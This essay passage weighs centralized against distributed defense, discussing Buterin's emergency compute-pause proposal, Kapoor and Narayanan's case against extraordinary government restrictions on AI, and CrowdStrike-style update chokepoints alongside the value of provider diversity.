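Buterin does accept a chokepoint in an emergency if the people who control it have very little discretion. In January 2025 he proposed a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. The large machines used for AI would need new permission every week from three international bodies. Each permission would be valid for all the machines or none, so the bodies could not favor a friend or punish a rival. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have much more discretion,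 since they decide every day what to block and for whom.

### The cost of exceptional government powers

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a related argument against "extraordinary" government restrictions on AI companies. They use the word for measures that respond to expected rather than demonstrated harm, restrict people who did not cause it, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. They think a measure needs stronger justification the more of these features it has.

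Critics of central control use encryption as their main historical example. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have weakened one of the most useful defenses ordinary people have.

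Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions on AI to keep growing. Open-weight models are only months behind the best ones, so a government that wants to stop a dangerous ability from spreading would have to restrict those models too, and perhaps approve every new release. They call this approach brittle because it depends on one chokepoint, and a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. They prefer to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it wherever it starts.

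They admit that governments are bad at building resilience, which takes money, laws and cooperation among many agencies. But the president can restrict a few companies with one order, so restrictions are tempting even when they work less well.

Their argument is stronger against bans than against central defense in general. For example, they recommend better screening of DNA orders, which works at a chokepoint. A company can also replace Falcon more easily than an AI developer can choose another government, though doing so on thousands of machines takes time.

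### Replies from the side of speed

The best argument for central defense is that most owners have no comparable alternative. Cloudflare can send out a rule within seconds, while many owners took weeks to patch the React flaw. Even ECU Health, which has its own IT staff and an emergency plan, took more than two hours to reach the executive on call. A small clinic may have nobody to call, and without a central defense it would be more independent but easier to attack.

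A large provider also learns from all its customers. At the hearing, Meyers compared this to immunity in a community, because an attack on one customer helps CrowdStrike protect the others. Separate owners could share warnings, but someone would have to collect and check them, which would create another central organization.

More providers would limit the damage from any one of them. Representative Bennie Thompson asked for this at the hearing, where Swalwell put CrowdStrike's share of the endpoint security market at 17.7%. Suppose each provider has a 1% chance of a disastrous update in a given year. If one provider protects every machine, there is a 1% chance that all of them crash. If five providers each protect a fifth, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 5%, but each disaster hits only a fifth of the machines. The average loss is the same, but it becomes extremely unlikely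 that all the machines crash at once.

A hospital could split its machines between two security products, so that a faulty update to one product would leave some machines working. It would then have to maintain both products, and an intruder could enter the network by getting past only the weaker one, as in Varian's weakest-link case.

CrowdStrike may already have some of the evidence that could settle how valuable fast updates are. Its customers now choose whether to get new files early or late, so it could compare how often attackers break into each group. If the late group suffered no more break-ins than similar customers in the early group, there would be little reason to send files to everyone within minutes. The July outage would seem a reasonable tradeoff for speed if the late group suffered many more, though the outage could still have been avoided.

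Proof that small owners can defend themselves quickly would help Buterin's case most. If AI tools let clinics and shops patch their own servers within a day or two, a shared filter would save them little time. A hijacked security update that reached millions of machines would also strengthen his case, since the largest failure so far was an accident. The test of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is whether governments lift emergency restrictions on a model once anyone can download an equally capable one, or extend the restrictions to the new model.
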